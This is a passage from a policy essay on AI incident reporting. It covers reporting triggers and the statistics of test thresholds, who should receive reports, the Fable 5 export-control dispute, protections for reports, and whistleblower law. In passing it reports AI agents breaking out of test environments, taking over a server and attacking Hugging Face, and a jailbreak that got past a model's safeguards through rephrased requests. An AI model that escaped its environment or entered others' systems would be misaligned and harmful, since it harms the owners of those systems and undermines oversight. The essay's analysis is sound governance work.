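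Candid reports are also harder to get for near misses than for harms. A useful near-miss report explains what the engineers knew and which safeguard nearly failed, and a prosecutor or plaintiff would want the same information. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with several goals may need several reporting systems, such as a voluntary one for learning and a separate one for accountability. Near misses would fit the voluntary system, and serious harms the accountability system. Events like the visa forms don't fit neatly into either, because they harmed nobody but crossed into someone else's system. Compulsory reports seem justified for those events, because the affected party may have no other way to find out. The Philadelphia police, for example, did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them.

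### The case for test results

A test result is the earliest warning a developer can give. In July Anthropic defended its tests by saying that before releasing a model "we don't yet know what it is capable of", according to PBS. If developers test models for that reason, officials have reason to want the results too, particularly when hospitals or power companies would need months to prepare.

Developers have accepted in voluntary commitments that a model's capabilities alone can be a reason to report. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) records that Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than the second level of Anthropic's safety scale. Google's framework also linked notification to a "Critical Capability Level". A separate industry information-sharing agreement covers "capabilities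 of concern", along with threats and vulnerabilities, though the institute found the details of how it is used unclear. But a company can change its own policy at any time, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

The hardest part is deciding which test results to report, because a model's risk depends on more than its abilities. A model that can write malware is less dangerous on an isolated machine than on the open internet, and a developer's safeguards may block almost every harmful request. Test scores are also noisy, which matters a great deal if a single score can create a legal duty.

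Suppose a law requires a report when a model completes at least 10 of 20 hacking tasks. The legislature wants to hear about models that succeed at least half the time. If a model has the same probability *p* of completing each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of a report is:

P(report) = the sum, from k = 10 to 20, of C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k)

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from 20. The table gives the result for three models, and for a longer test with a threshold of 50 passes in 100 tasks.

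| Model's true success rate | Chance of a report: 10 of 20 | Chance of a report: 50 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 24% | 3% |
| 50% | 59% | 54% |
| 60% | 87% | 98% |

On the short test, the developer would have to report the 40% model about a quarter of the time, although its true rate is below the line. The 60% model would go unreported about 13% of the time. With 100 tasks, these errors fall to about 3% and 2%. A model exactly at the line has a roughly even chance of being reported, however many tasks the developer uses.

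Repeated tests make this worse. A developer that ran the short test on five versions of the 40% model would have about a 75% chance of at least one reportable score, if the results were independent. A developer that wanted to avoid a report could run the short test three times on the 60% model and rely on the lowest score, which would have about a 34% chance of falling below the threshold. The law would therefore need to specify which runs count, or require the developer to submit all of them.

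In a two-stage test, the developer would first run 20 tasks and, if the model passed at least eight, would have to run 100 new ones. The developer would have to report a model that passed at least 50 of those. The 40% model would reach the second stage about 58% of the time but be reported about 2% of the time, while the 60% model would go unreported about 4% of the time. Developers would do more testing, but officials would receive far fewer false alarms than under the short test alone.

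These figures assume that each task gives new information. Real tasks often resemble one another, so a model that has learned one trick might use it to pass 30 of them. A hundred similar tasks can then provide little more information than 20 different ones.

### Does the duty reward developers for not looking?

If the duty starts at a test result, a developer can avoid reporting by not running the test. Near-miss reporting creates a similar incentive to monitor less, since a company that keeps few logs will find few near misses. Starting the duty at harm largely avoids this problem, because victims may notice harm that the developer missed.

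Anthropic's experience in October shows why a company might worry. It searched its own transcripts and disclosed cases that nobody else had connected to it. The White House then warned that disclosure was "not optional", which *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes as the first action of the White House's new task force. The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and newspapers around the world covered the visa forms. A competitor that had never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to disclose and would have avoided all of this.

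That does not prove the criticism will make companies search less. HuffPost reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards reliably caught such behaviour. Developers also have their own reasons to test models, because they need to know what they are selling and a failure after release would usually hurt them more than an embarrassing report before it. But these reasons are weakest when a dangerous ability would mostly harm other people, which is when the state most needs the information.

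The usual reply is that lawmakers must pair a duty to report with a duty to test. A company would then break the law by failing to test, and would gain little from ignorance. The EU has gone furthest in requiring tests, through Article 55 and the code of practice. California, New York and Illinois mostly let developers design their own assessments.

A duty to test works only if the tests are good enough. Suppose a model would complete 60% of the hacking tasks with good tools and careful prompting, but only 40% with a low-effort set-up. With the low-effort set-up, the developer would avoid a report about 76% of the time on a 20-task test and about 97% of the time on a 100-task test. The larger test makes a report less likely because it measures the 40% rate more precisely, and that rate understates what the model can do. Regulators would therefore need to specify the effort as well as the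 number of tasks, for instance by requiring the tools, time and prompting that a determined attacker would use.

A duty to test cannot cover a danger that nobody has thought of. Regulators could list tests for hacking and biological weapons, but a list written in 2026 might omit the danger that matters most in 2028. A broader requirement to investigate "any serious risk" would cover unknown dangers in theory, but it would leave the developer to decide what to investigate.

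A simpler solution is to make developers report every result from a fixed set of tests, whether or not the model passes. Biden's revoked executive order came close to this. Developers would have less reason to seek low scores than under a rule that requires a report only above a threshold. Officials could also see a score rise from 20% to 45% over several models, instead of hearing nothing until it crossed 50%. Developers could still run weak tests to avoid the unwelcome attention that high scores might bring, so outsiders would have to repeat some of the tests.

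### Too many reports or too few

The earlier the duty starts, the more reports there will be about things that come to nothing. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to miss a real danger than to read a needless report. If it is 100 times as bad, officials should want a report whenever the chance of real danger exceeds about 1%. For a model that might help someone kill thousands of people, the ratio would be far higher.

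This calculation counts every needless report as the same small burden, which is accurate only while officials can keep up. An office with three analysts might read its first hundred reports carefully but barely look at the next thousand. A serious failure could also go unnoticed among dozens of trivial ones, either because the developer meant to hide it or because its lawyers preferred to report everything.

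The available numbers do not suggest that reports of actual events would overwhelm a properly staffed office. The TechRadar columnist's higher estimate is more than 80 cases, or roughly 20 a month if they all fell between July and October. Near misses would add many more. According to the October guidance, operators should expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so an agent's failed attempts to leave its test environment may become routine. The total would also depend on how events are counted, since the Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents but called for one report.

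Lawmakers can limit the number of reports without losing the information. They could require a prompt report whenever an agent reaches somebody else's system without permission, and let developers group contained near misses by cause in a monthly or quarterly summary. Developers could submit test results on a fixed schedule and notify regulators immediately only when a confirmed result showed an ability that officials had named in advance. Under these rules, developers would report the visa forms and the Medicare breach promptly and include a hundred failed login attempts in the summary.

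A trigger that is too low is also easier to correct than one that is too high. Officials who receive too many reports can see which kinds never prove useful and stop asking for them. If they receive none, they cannot tell whether the models are safe, the trigger is too high or the developers have not looked for dangerous capabilities. This favours starting with a fairly low trigger and raising it with experience, provided that the regulator can change the details, as New York's can to some extent but California's cannot.

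## Who should receive the reports, and how can their contents be protected?

A low trigger gives the government sensitive material earlier and in larger amounts. Officials need the details of a finding such as the server takeover to respond to it, but a thief, a foreign spy or a lawyer suing the company would want them too. The recipient must therefore be able to act on reports and keep them safe, and developers must trust it enough to write honestly.

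### Four kinds of recipient

Wei and Heim distinguish reporting systems run by regulators from those run by government agencies that do not regulate. AI laws and proposals so far suggest four kinds of office that could receive reports. The ratings below are judgements, since no AI reporting scheme has run long enough for its performance to be measured.

| Recipient | Expertise | Power to act | Secrecy | Developer's likely candour |
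|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency office (California's Office of Emergency Services) | Strong on disasters, some on cybersecurity, little on AI models | Can warn and coordinate, but cannot fine a developer | Moderate, because it works with many other bodies | Moderate |
| Sector regulator (New York's Department of Financial Services; for AI itself, the EU's AI Office) | Strong on supervising companies; New York must hire AI specialists | Strong | Moderate to good | Low where a report can lead to a fine |
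| Technical institute (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in the US Commerce Department) | Strong on testing models | None of its own | Good, if it has secure systems | High, if the institute is independent |
| Security or defence agency (the NSA) | Strong on cyberattacks and foreign threats | Strong influence, often informal | Best | Mixed |

An emergency office is most useful once an incident is under way, because its staff already know whom to call at hospitals, utilities and police forces. They are less equipped to interpret a test result before anything has happened.

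A regulator can demand action. The European Commission, for example, can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But a company reporting to a body that can punish it will have lawyers edit the report, and they may remove the engineers' doubts, which are often the most useful part.

Engineers can speak more freely to a technical institute that cannot fine them, but an institute that understands a danger may only be able to persuade others to act. Its independence also matters. CAISI has no power to restrict a model, but its parent department used export controls to do so in June 2026. A developer that confides in CAISI may reasonably worry about who else in the department will read the report.

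A security agency can compare a report with classified intelligence and has long experience of keeping secrets. But it may want to use what it learns, and developers may fear pressure they cannot challenge. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael, who is designing the White House's reporting process, promised to use export controls and other executive tools against uncooperative AI companies.

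No single office does well on all four counts, so it makes sense to divide the work. The developer would send one report to one address. Technical staff there would read it first, send their assessment within a fixed time to an office that can give orders, and tell emergency officials only what they need to prepare. California's law allows some of this but does not require it. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may pass incident reports to other state agencies or the federal government, but they are not required to have an AI specialist read them.

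### The Fable 5 directive

Developers have a recent example of what can happen when the government learns of a weakness. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers found a way to phrase requests so that Fable 5 identified software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

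Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with White House officials on 11 June. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day, according to Fortune (2026). On 12 June officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. When the company refused, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. The order arrived at about 5:20 p.m., and Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, The Decoder reports. The company could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

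The department let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

Anthropic lost a flagship product because of the order, about a day after the White House heard of the finding. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* notes that the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier and that its latest valuation exceeded $900 billion. Any developer could conclude that keeping a written account of a weakness is dangerous.

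But Amazon reported this weakness, not Anthropic, so the case cannot show how the government treats a company that reports on itself. Officials said they acted because of how Anthropic responded. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) relays that complaint from a senior official, and NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* quotes another official calling export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". If that is true, a developer that reported a bypass early and offered to fix it might have kept its model online.

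Several important facts about the case remain unknown or disputed:

- **How the finding reached the government.** Fortune's sources say that Jassy brought it up on a call scheduled for another purpose. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, relaying Politico, says that Amazon was responding to a government request for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies also called officials.
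- **How dangerous it was.** Axios' sources said that Amazon had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security. Anthropic said that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. The security expert Katie Moussouris also thought the response was disproportionate, though she had reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request.
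- **Whether it was the real reason.** The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, a Washington Post story, reports that officials had considered export controls weeks before. They had approved 111 organisations for early access to Mythos and then learned that about 50 more had received it, including a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said that the administration first threatened the controls on 12 June.
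- **Whether the order was lawful.** Lutnick relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on the risk that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China or Russia would obtain the models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the weights never left the United States. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

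Anthropic also complained about the process in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company accepted that the state should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

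The Amazon finding had gone to a Treasury secretary concerned about attacks on the financial system, and there was no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the finding would have scored low on the first measure because other models could do the same.

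CAISI later tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. It is not publicly known whether CAISI assessed Amazon's report before the order. A technical review might have led to the same decision, but the government would have had reasons it could give the company.

When the export controls ended, Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, so the episode did not make it promise less reporting. But because the company made that promise after 18 days under the controls, the promise does not show that it felt free to be candid.

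### Trade secrets, hazardous details and admissions

A report can harm its author or the public in different ways, and each calls for its own protection.

| What is at risk | Example | Who might use it | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | How the company trained the model | Competitors | Exemption from public-records law, and a duty of confidentiality on officials |
| Information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm | The prompts that made the model break into a server | Criminals and foreign spies | Need-to-know access, secure transmission, and fewer copies of the details |
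| Admissions | "Our monitor raised an alarm and we ignored it" | Regulators, prosecutors and people suing the company | Use restrictions, which limit how others may use a report against the company that filed it |

These protections cannot replace one another. A public-records exemption lets an office refuse a journalist's request, but it does not stop hackers, and it usually does not stop a court from ordering the office or the company to hand over a document. Encryption protects against hackers but not against a prosecutor who receives the report lawfully.

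The protections in California and EU law concentrate on trade secrets and security. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) does much more to protect admissions made in reports. It covers operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, and their reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, Article 78 | CIRCIA |
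|---|---|---|---|
| Public access | Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law | Authorities must protect trade secrets, including source code | Reports are exempt from federal, state and local public-records laws |
| Access inside government | Only staff with a specific need to know may see internal-use summaries | Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must secure it and must delete it when they no longer need it | Federal agencies may use reports only for listed purposes, such as countering a cyber threat |
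| Passing reports on | To the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies | To other EU authorities, and to foreign regulators that have a confidentiality agreement | To federal agencies for the listed purposes |
| Use against the company | No restriction in the reporting section | No general restriction | Courts cannot admit the report as evidence, and regulators face limits on using it |

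SB 53's text, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, applies the need-to-know rule only to reports about internal use, although incident reports may contain equally hazardous details. Before passing on an incident report, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. They still decide whether to share it, and a later recipient may be less careful.

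Article 78 sensibly requires officials to collect no more information than they need, which leaves less for anyone to steal from the government. It applies to everything that developers submit under Article 55, including incident reports. But it also protects the conduct of investigations and criminal and administrative proceedings, so it does not stop the Commission from using a report in a case against the company that wrote it.

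### Keeping hazardous details safe

In an early overview of AI incident reporting, Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues warn against widely sharing information about threats that nobody has fixed yet or incidents whose details could advance AI research in dangerous directions. They support reports that a regulator keeps confidential.

Regulators can be hacked too. In January 2024 an intruder broke into a CISA system that stored security plans and vulnerability assessments from chemical plants, many of which were legally required to submit them. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had copied the data but warned the plants that someone might have seen it. An office that collected findings from every frontier developer would be a more attractive target.

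Each additional copy increases the danger. Suppose that every office holding a report has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among *n* offices is:

P(leak) = 1 − 0.98^n

If each office that receives a report has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five offices and about 33% with 20. The FRONTIER Act would send incident reports to every state attorney general who opted in. That would make it harder for a federal agency to suppress a report, but the states' copies should not include working attack code.

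Developers should encrypt reports before sending them, and the recipient should store the decryption keys separately from the files and log each time someone opens a report. The safest way to share the most dangerous material is to have cleared inspectors read it at the developer's offices, although the developer then controls the only copy.

### Keeping admissions out of court

The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA calls for companies to produce a detailed written record of an incident. Hoefer says this includes tamper-resistant logs, a root-cause analysis and a post-incident report. These records help prevent future incidents, but they could also help someone prove negligence.

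CIRCIA's main protection covers the report but not the facts in it. Nobody can use the report in a trial or obtain it through discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit demands documents from the other. The same applies to drafts and other records created solely to prepare the report. But the company must still hand over its ordinary records. If an engineer wrote "ignore the alarm" in a chat message and the company later admitted this in its report, a plaintiff could not use the report but could demand the message.

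Federal, state and local governments may not regulate or punish a company based on information they obtained solely through its report to CISA. Regulators that accept a CISA report in place of one they would otherwise require are exempt from this limit. If a company fails to report and CISA subpoenas it, CISA can pass the answers to prosecutors and regulators. A company that reports on time is therefore in a better legal position than one that waits to be asked.

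An AI law should not copy these rules unchanged. Congress wrote CIRCIA for companies that other people had attacked, but in the Hugging Face break-in, the developer's own agents were the attackers. Under the same rules, a developer whose carelessness harmed someone would get as much protection as a hospital hit by ransomware. CIRCIA also allows agencies to use reports to investigate crimes arising from the incident. When a hospital is attacked, the suspect is usually an outsider, but after an AI incident it could be the developer that filed the report.

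A better version for AI would keep the report itself out of private lawsuits and bar the regulator from fining a developer solely on the basis of what it promptly admitted. The regulator could still order the developer to fix the problem, and could fine it based on other evidence. False or late reports would get no protection. These limits on use could be more generous for capability findings, because a finding can be made before anyone has been hurt, when there is no victim who would need it in court.

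Illinois does the opposite and gives every report to an official who can sue. There is an argument for this too, since victims may reasonably object if the state knows that a company ignored an alarm and cannot act on that knowledge. But that argument concerns incidents with victims, and a state could treat those more strictly than near misses and test results.

### When the recipient could use the weakness: China's 2021 rule

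All of these protections depend on the recipient being trustworthy. China's rules on software vulnerabilities, in force since September 2021, illustrate the risk of reporting to a recipient that might want to exploit what it learns.

Companies that provide software or network equipment in China must report any flaw they discover in their products within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Repairs often take longer, so the ministry can hold details of flaws that attackers could still use. The platform must share these details with China's national cyber emergency team and a centre linked to the police. The rules also bar people from giving details of unpublished flaws to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

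The route from the ministry to China's intelligence services is fairly well documented. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traces how reported flaws can pass through the emergency team to partners that include part of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The industry ministry also enforces its demand for early notice. In late 2021 it suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. An Alibaba engineer had reported the flaw to the software's maintainers first.

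The evidence that China uses the reports for attacks is weaker. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2022) said that China-based hackers were exploiting more previously unknown flaws, and that this probably reflected the first year of the new rules. The timing fits, but the hackers might also have found or bought more flaws, or defenders might have become better at noticing attacks. No Chinese state attack appears to have been publicly traced to a compulsory report.

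There is stronger evidence that such use is plausible. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2021 that Chinese hackers had used an iPhone exploit against Uyghurs before Apple fixed the flaw. A researcher had demonstrated the exploit at a Chinese hacking contest in 2018, almost three years before the reporting rule took effect, so the case shows that the state was interested in such flaws but not that it misuses the reports.

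Other governments face the same temptation. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years so that it could exploit the flaw itself. Somebody then stole EternalBlue, the tool the NSA used to do this, and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many computers still lacked it in May, when the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to disrupt British hospitals and many other organisations.

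In the server example, the model found a flaw that nobody had recorded, so a report to the NSA would give the agency both a new flaw and a method for finding more. Legislators could reduce the conflict between the agency's attack and defence work by requiring the recipient to tell the software's maker within a fixed time, keeping the reports away from staff who plan attacks, and having an outside inspector check the access logs. A civilian technical institute would be a safer first recipient, with the NSA receiving only the parts it needs for defence.

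### Dividing a biological finding into three documents

A developer can also limit the danger by writing reports in tiers, so that each reader sees only the detail their job requires. Suppose a company tests whether an unreleased model, with its safeguards switched off, helps people without laboratory training plan one step in making a dangerous pathogen. It recruits 60 volunteers and assigns half to use the model and the rest to use only the internet. Expert graders pass 18 of the 30 plans made with the model (60%) and six of the 30 made without it (20%).

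| Document | Who reads it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | Anyone | In a test, one of our unreleased models gave substantial help with biological work that could cause mass harm. Nobody outside the company can use it. We have informed the authorities and will publish an update within 60 days. |
| Regulator's summary | Named officials | The design of the test, both pass rates, how the graders worked, who has access to the weights, how well the safeguards perform when switched on, and what the company proposes to do |
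| Restricted annex | A few biologists with security clearance, on a computer with no network connection | The pathogen, the step, the prompts, the volunteers' plans and the graders' notes |

An official could decide from the summary whether to ask for a delay in the model's release, because that decision depends mostly on whether the figure is 60% or 20%, rather than on the name of the pathogen. Some people outside the regulator would need only the name. For instance, companies that make DNA to order might need to screen orders for particular sequences, so the biologists could send them a short warning that did not mention the model.

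The summary is the weak point, because a developer could describe alarming results in mild language and an official who never saw the annex could not tell. At least one independent specialist should therefore read both documents and certify that the summary is fair.

If the annex stays at the developer's offices, the regulator also needs a way to check that nobody changes it later. The developer can give the regulator a cryptographic hash of the file, which is a short string of characters calculated with a public formula. Changing even one letter in the annex would produce a different hash, so an inspector who recalculated it would notice. The developer should add a long random code to the file first, or someone who obtained the hash could use it to test guesses about a short document's contents. A matching hash shows that the annex has not changed, but not that it was complete or truthful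 to begin with.

Even the public notice is risky because it tells thieves that the company has a model worth stealing. The regulator might therefore let the company delay the notice for a few weeks while it secures the model's weights better. That delay would need a firm limit, or the company could keep extending it until the model was on sale.

### How much should the public know?

Publication lets people outside government check both the developer and the state. After the Fable 5 order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). They could do so because Anthropic had published its side of the dispute. If the finding and the order had both stayed secret, few independent experts could have challenged the government's judgement.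 Secrecy would also hide any failure by officials to act on an alarming report.

Other developers also need to know. Stein-Perlman and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 51 experts on AI safety and governance in which 96% agreed that leading AI companies should report accidents and near misses to appropriate state bodies and to one another. Sharing reports this way could warn the companies best placed to find the same problem in their own models, without making it public. The reports would still have to leave out trade secrets, and competitors might be reluctant to take part.

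Secrecy is most justified while a danger can still be exploited. Security researchers often give a software maker a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to repair a flaw before they publish the details. This works because publishing is safer after the repair. A dangerous biological method has no equivalent repair, and a developer cannot recall copies of a model whose weights are already public. A 90-day limit would suit the flaw that the model found in the server, but the prompts in the biological annex might have to stay secret indefinitely.

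Officials also argue that companies will disclose more if they know that their reports will not be made public. That is a good reason to withhold an engineer's account of a mistake, but not the fact that a dangerous finding exists. California's yearly summary must be anonymized, but there are so few frontier developers that a date or an unusual detail may identify the company. If officials remove every such detail, readers may learn little more than the number of reports.

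The public should hear promptly what kind of danger was found, whether anyone outside the company can use the model, and whether people need to protect themselves. Methods and prompts should stay restricted, and reviewers should check each year whether they still need to be. The reviewers should include someone from outside the office that holds the reports, because that office may have its own mistakes to hide.

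## How would a regulator find out that a report was withheld?

Confidentiality rules may make developers more willing to file reports, but they don't help officials notice when a developer hasn't filed one. If three months pass without a report, it may be because no model is dangerous, nobody ran the right test, nobody noticed the result, or the company decided to keep quiet. In the example of the model that took over a server on a closed test network, usually only the company's own records would show which explanation is correct.

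| Reason for silence | What the company's records would show |
|---|---|
| No danger | Demanding hacking tests, which the model failed |
| No test | No hacking test, or only an easy one |
| No detection | A log of the takeover that nobody opened |
| No candour | Messages in which staff discuss the takeover and decide not to report it |

A company may also believe that the law doesn't apply to it. California's duties start at 10^26 computing operations, and developers don't have to publish how many they use. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as a large one. Officials who received no report from another company could not be sure that it owed them one.

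### What employees can report in California

An employee who saw the takeover can reveal it even if the company kept no record and nobody outside noticed, but speaking up can be expensive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes and other violations, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

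SB 53 partly fixes this. California labour law already protected any employee who told a government agency about a suspected violation of the law, and SB 53 created new violations to report. According to LawAI, any employee of a frontier developer is now protected if they tell the state that the company failed to report a critical safety incident, made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or, if it is a large developer, ignored its own safety framework.

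A smaller group, called "covered employees", can report a danger even if nobody has broken the law. These employees are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

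California doesn't require a developer to report the server takeover, so a company that kept quiet about it would not break its duty to report incidents. An engineer outside the safety team would have no violation to report unless the company had also misled the public or departed from its framework. A safety researcher who ran the test would be protected only if they had good reason to think the ability could lead to a catastrophe. LawAI expects this threshold to discourage people from coming forward because it is high and hard to calculate, and points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not meet it.

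The definition of a covered employee is also unclear. It could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people who manage catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide. Contractors are not covered, although developers often hire them to attack and evaluate models. If a contractor had run the server test, the person who knew most about the result might have no protection.

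Covered employees can take their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) notes that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The law does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press.

These rules make it harder to spot a missing report, because companies send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, while covered employees report catastrophic risks to the attorney general. SB 53 doesn't require the two offices to compare what they have received. Employees may also not know what their company has filed. LawAI sees a benefit in this, since a company can avoid needless calls to the attorney general by telling its staff when it has filed a report.

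Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. They must send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern and tell officers and directors about disclosures every quarter, except any the employee has accused. Directors who received these quarterly reports would find it hard to claim later that they had not known. But the company could often work out who wrote an anonymous message, particularly if only a few people had seen the test.

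If a company punishes a covered employee, the employee must first show that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. A court can stop the retaliation while the case continues. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. A lawsuit could cost the company more, though Luskin criticises SB 53 for not specifying back pay or damages.

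### The late changes to SB 53

Early drafts protected every employee, as well as contractors, board members and corporate officers. Legislators replaced dozens of lines between 2 and 5 September 2025, according to a December 2025 investigation by the San Francisco Public Press. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended the broader coverage three months earlier. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, and the campaign group Oakland Privacy both supported early drafts but criticised the final version. Federal laws for aviation, road vehicles and railways protect contractors.

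A spokesman for Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener's office would not say who asked for which change.

Under SB 53, a covered employee could warn the attorney general before a disaster. The list of critical safety incidents, most of which require harm, determines which employees are covered, but those employees may report a danger before harm occurs. The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material" without requiring that anyone has been hurt. Some of the criticism therefore overstates how narrow the law is, including the newspaper's comparison of whistleblower laws, which lists SB 53 as offering no protection before harm.

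Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower wording. He told the newspaper that some people would use these protections unfairly if too many had them, and that the companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. A related argument is that staff who manage these risks can judge them better, so their warnings should be more accurate. The trade-secrets argument is weaker than it looks, because SB 53 protects disclosures to officials and exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, so the bill could have given contractors the same right without letting them publish anything.

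New York relies on an existing state law that protects people who report "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". That law has no 50-person threshold, and LawAI notes that significant harm to a single person can be enough. An employee in New York who knew about the server test would therefore have less to prove than one in California.

### The federal whistleblower bill

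Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Congress in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect more people than SB 53, and its remedies are more explicit.

| | SB 53's protections for covered employees | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for risks of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
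| What they may report | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the frontier AI rules | A violation of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" |
| Outside recipients | Attorney general or a federal authority | Regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress |
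| Remedies | Court orders and legal fees, plus remedies under other state laws | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal fees |

Under the federal bill, employers also could not use contracts to waive these rights or force a dispute into arbitration. An employee would complain to the Labor Department first, and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days.

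Sayidali and colleagues praise the bill for protecting warnings about dangers that are not illegal. The bill's wording is slightly narrower, because the employee must reasonably believe that the company failed to respond appropriately to the danger. Suppose the developer in the example had locked the model away after the test but told nobody. An employee might consider that response inadequate, but the company could answer that no federal law required it to report the result.

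The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither version offers whistleblowers a financial reward, unlike the securities regulator's programme for people who report fraud.

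### Records, inspections and direct questions

An inspector can uncover a finding that no employee is willing to reveal, but only if the company kept the evidence. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years any information they redact from published documents, but it doesn't require them to keep complete logs of their tests. The EU's voluntary code requires signatories to keep documentation about serious incidents for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute, but a company that never recognised an incident may have little documentation of it.

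SB 53 also does not give the Office of Emergency Services the power to inspect a company's records. The attorney general can subpoena documents under other California law, but normally needs a reason to start investigating. Random inspections would not require a tip. Suppose a developer ran 400 tests in a quarter and four revealed something reportable. An inspector who read 40 randomly chosen test records would have about a 34% chance of finding at least one of the four. Concentrating on hacking and biology tests would improve the odds, but a company could still run its most sensitive tests on a system it left out of those records.

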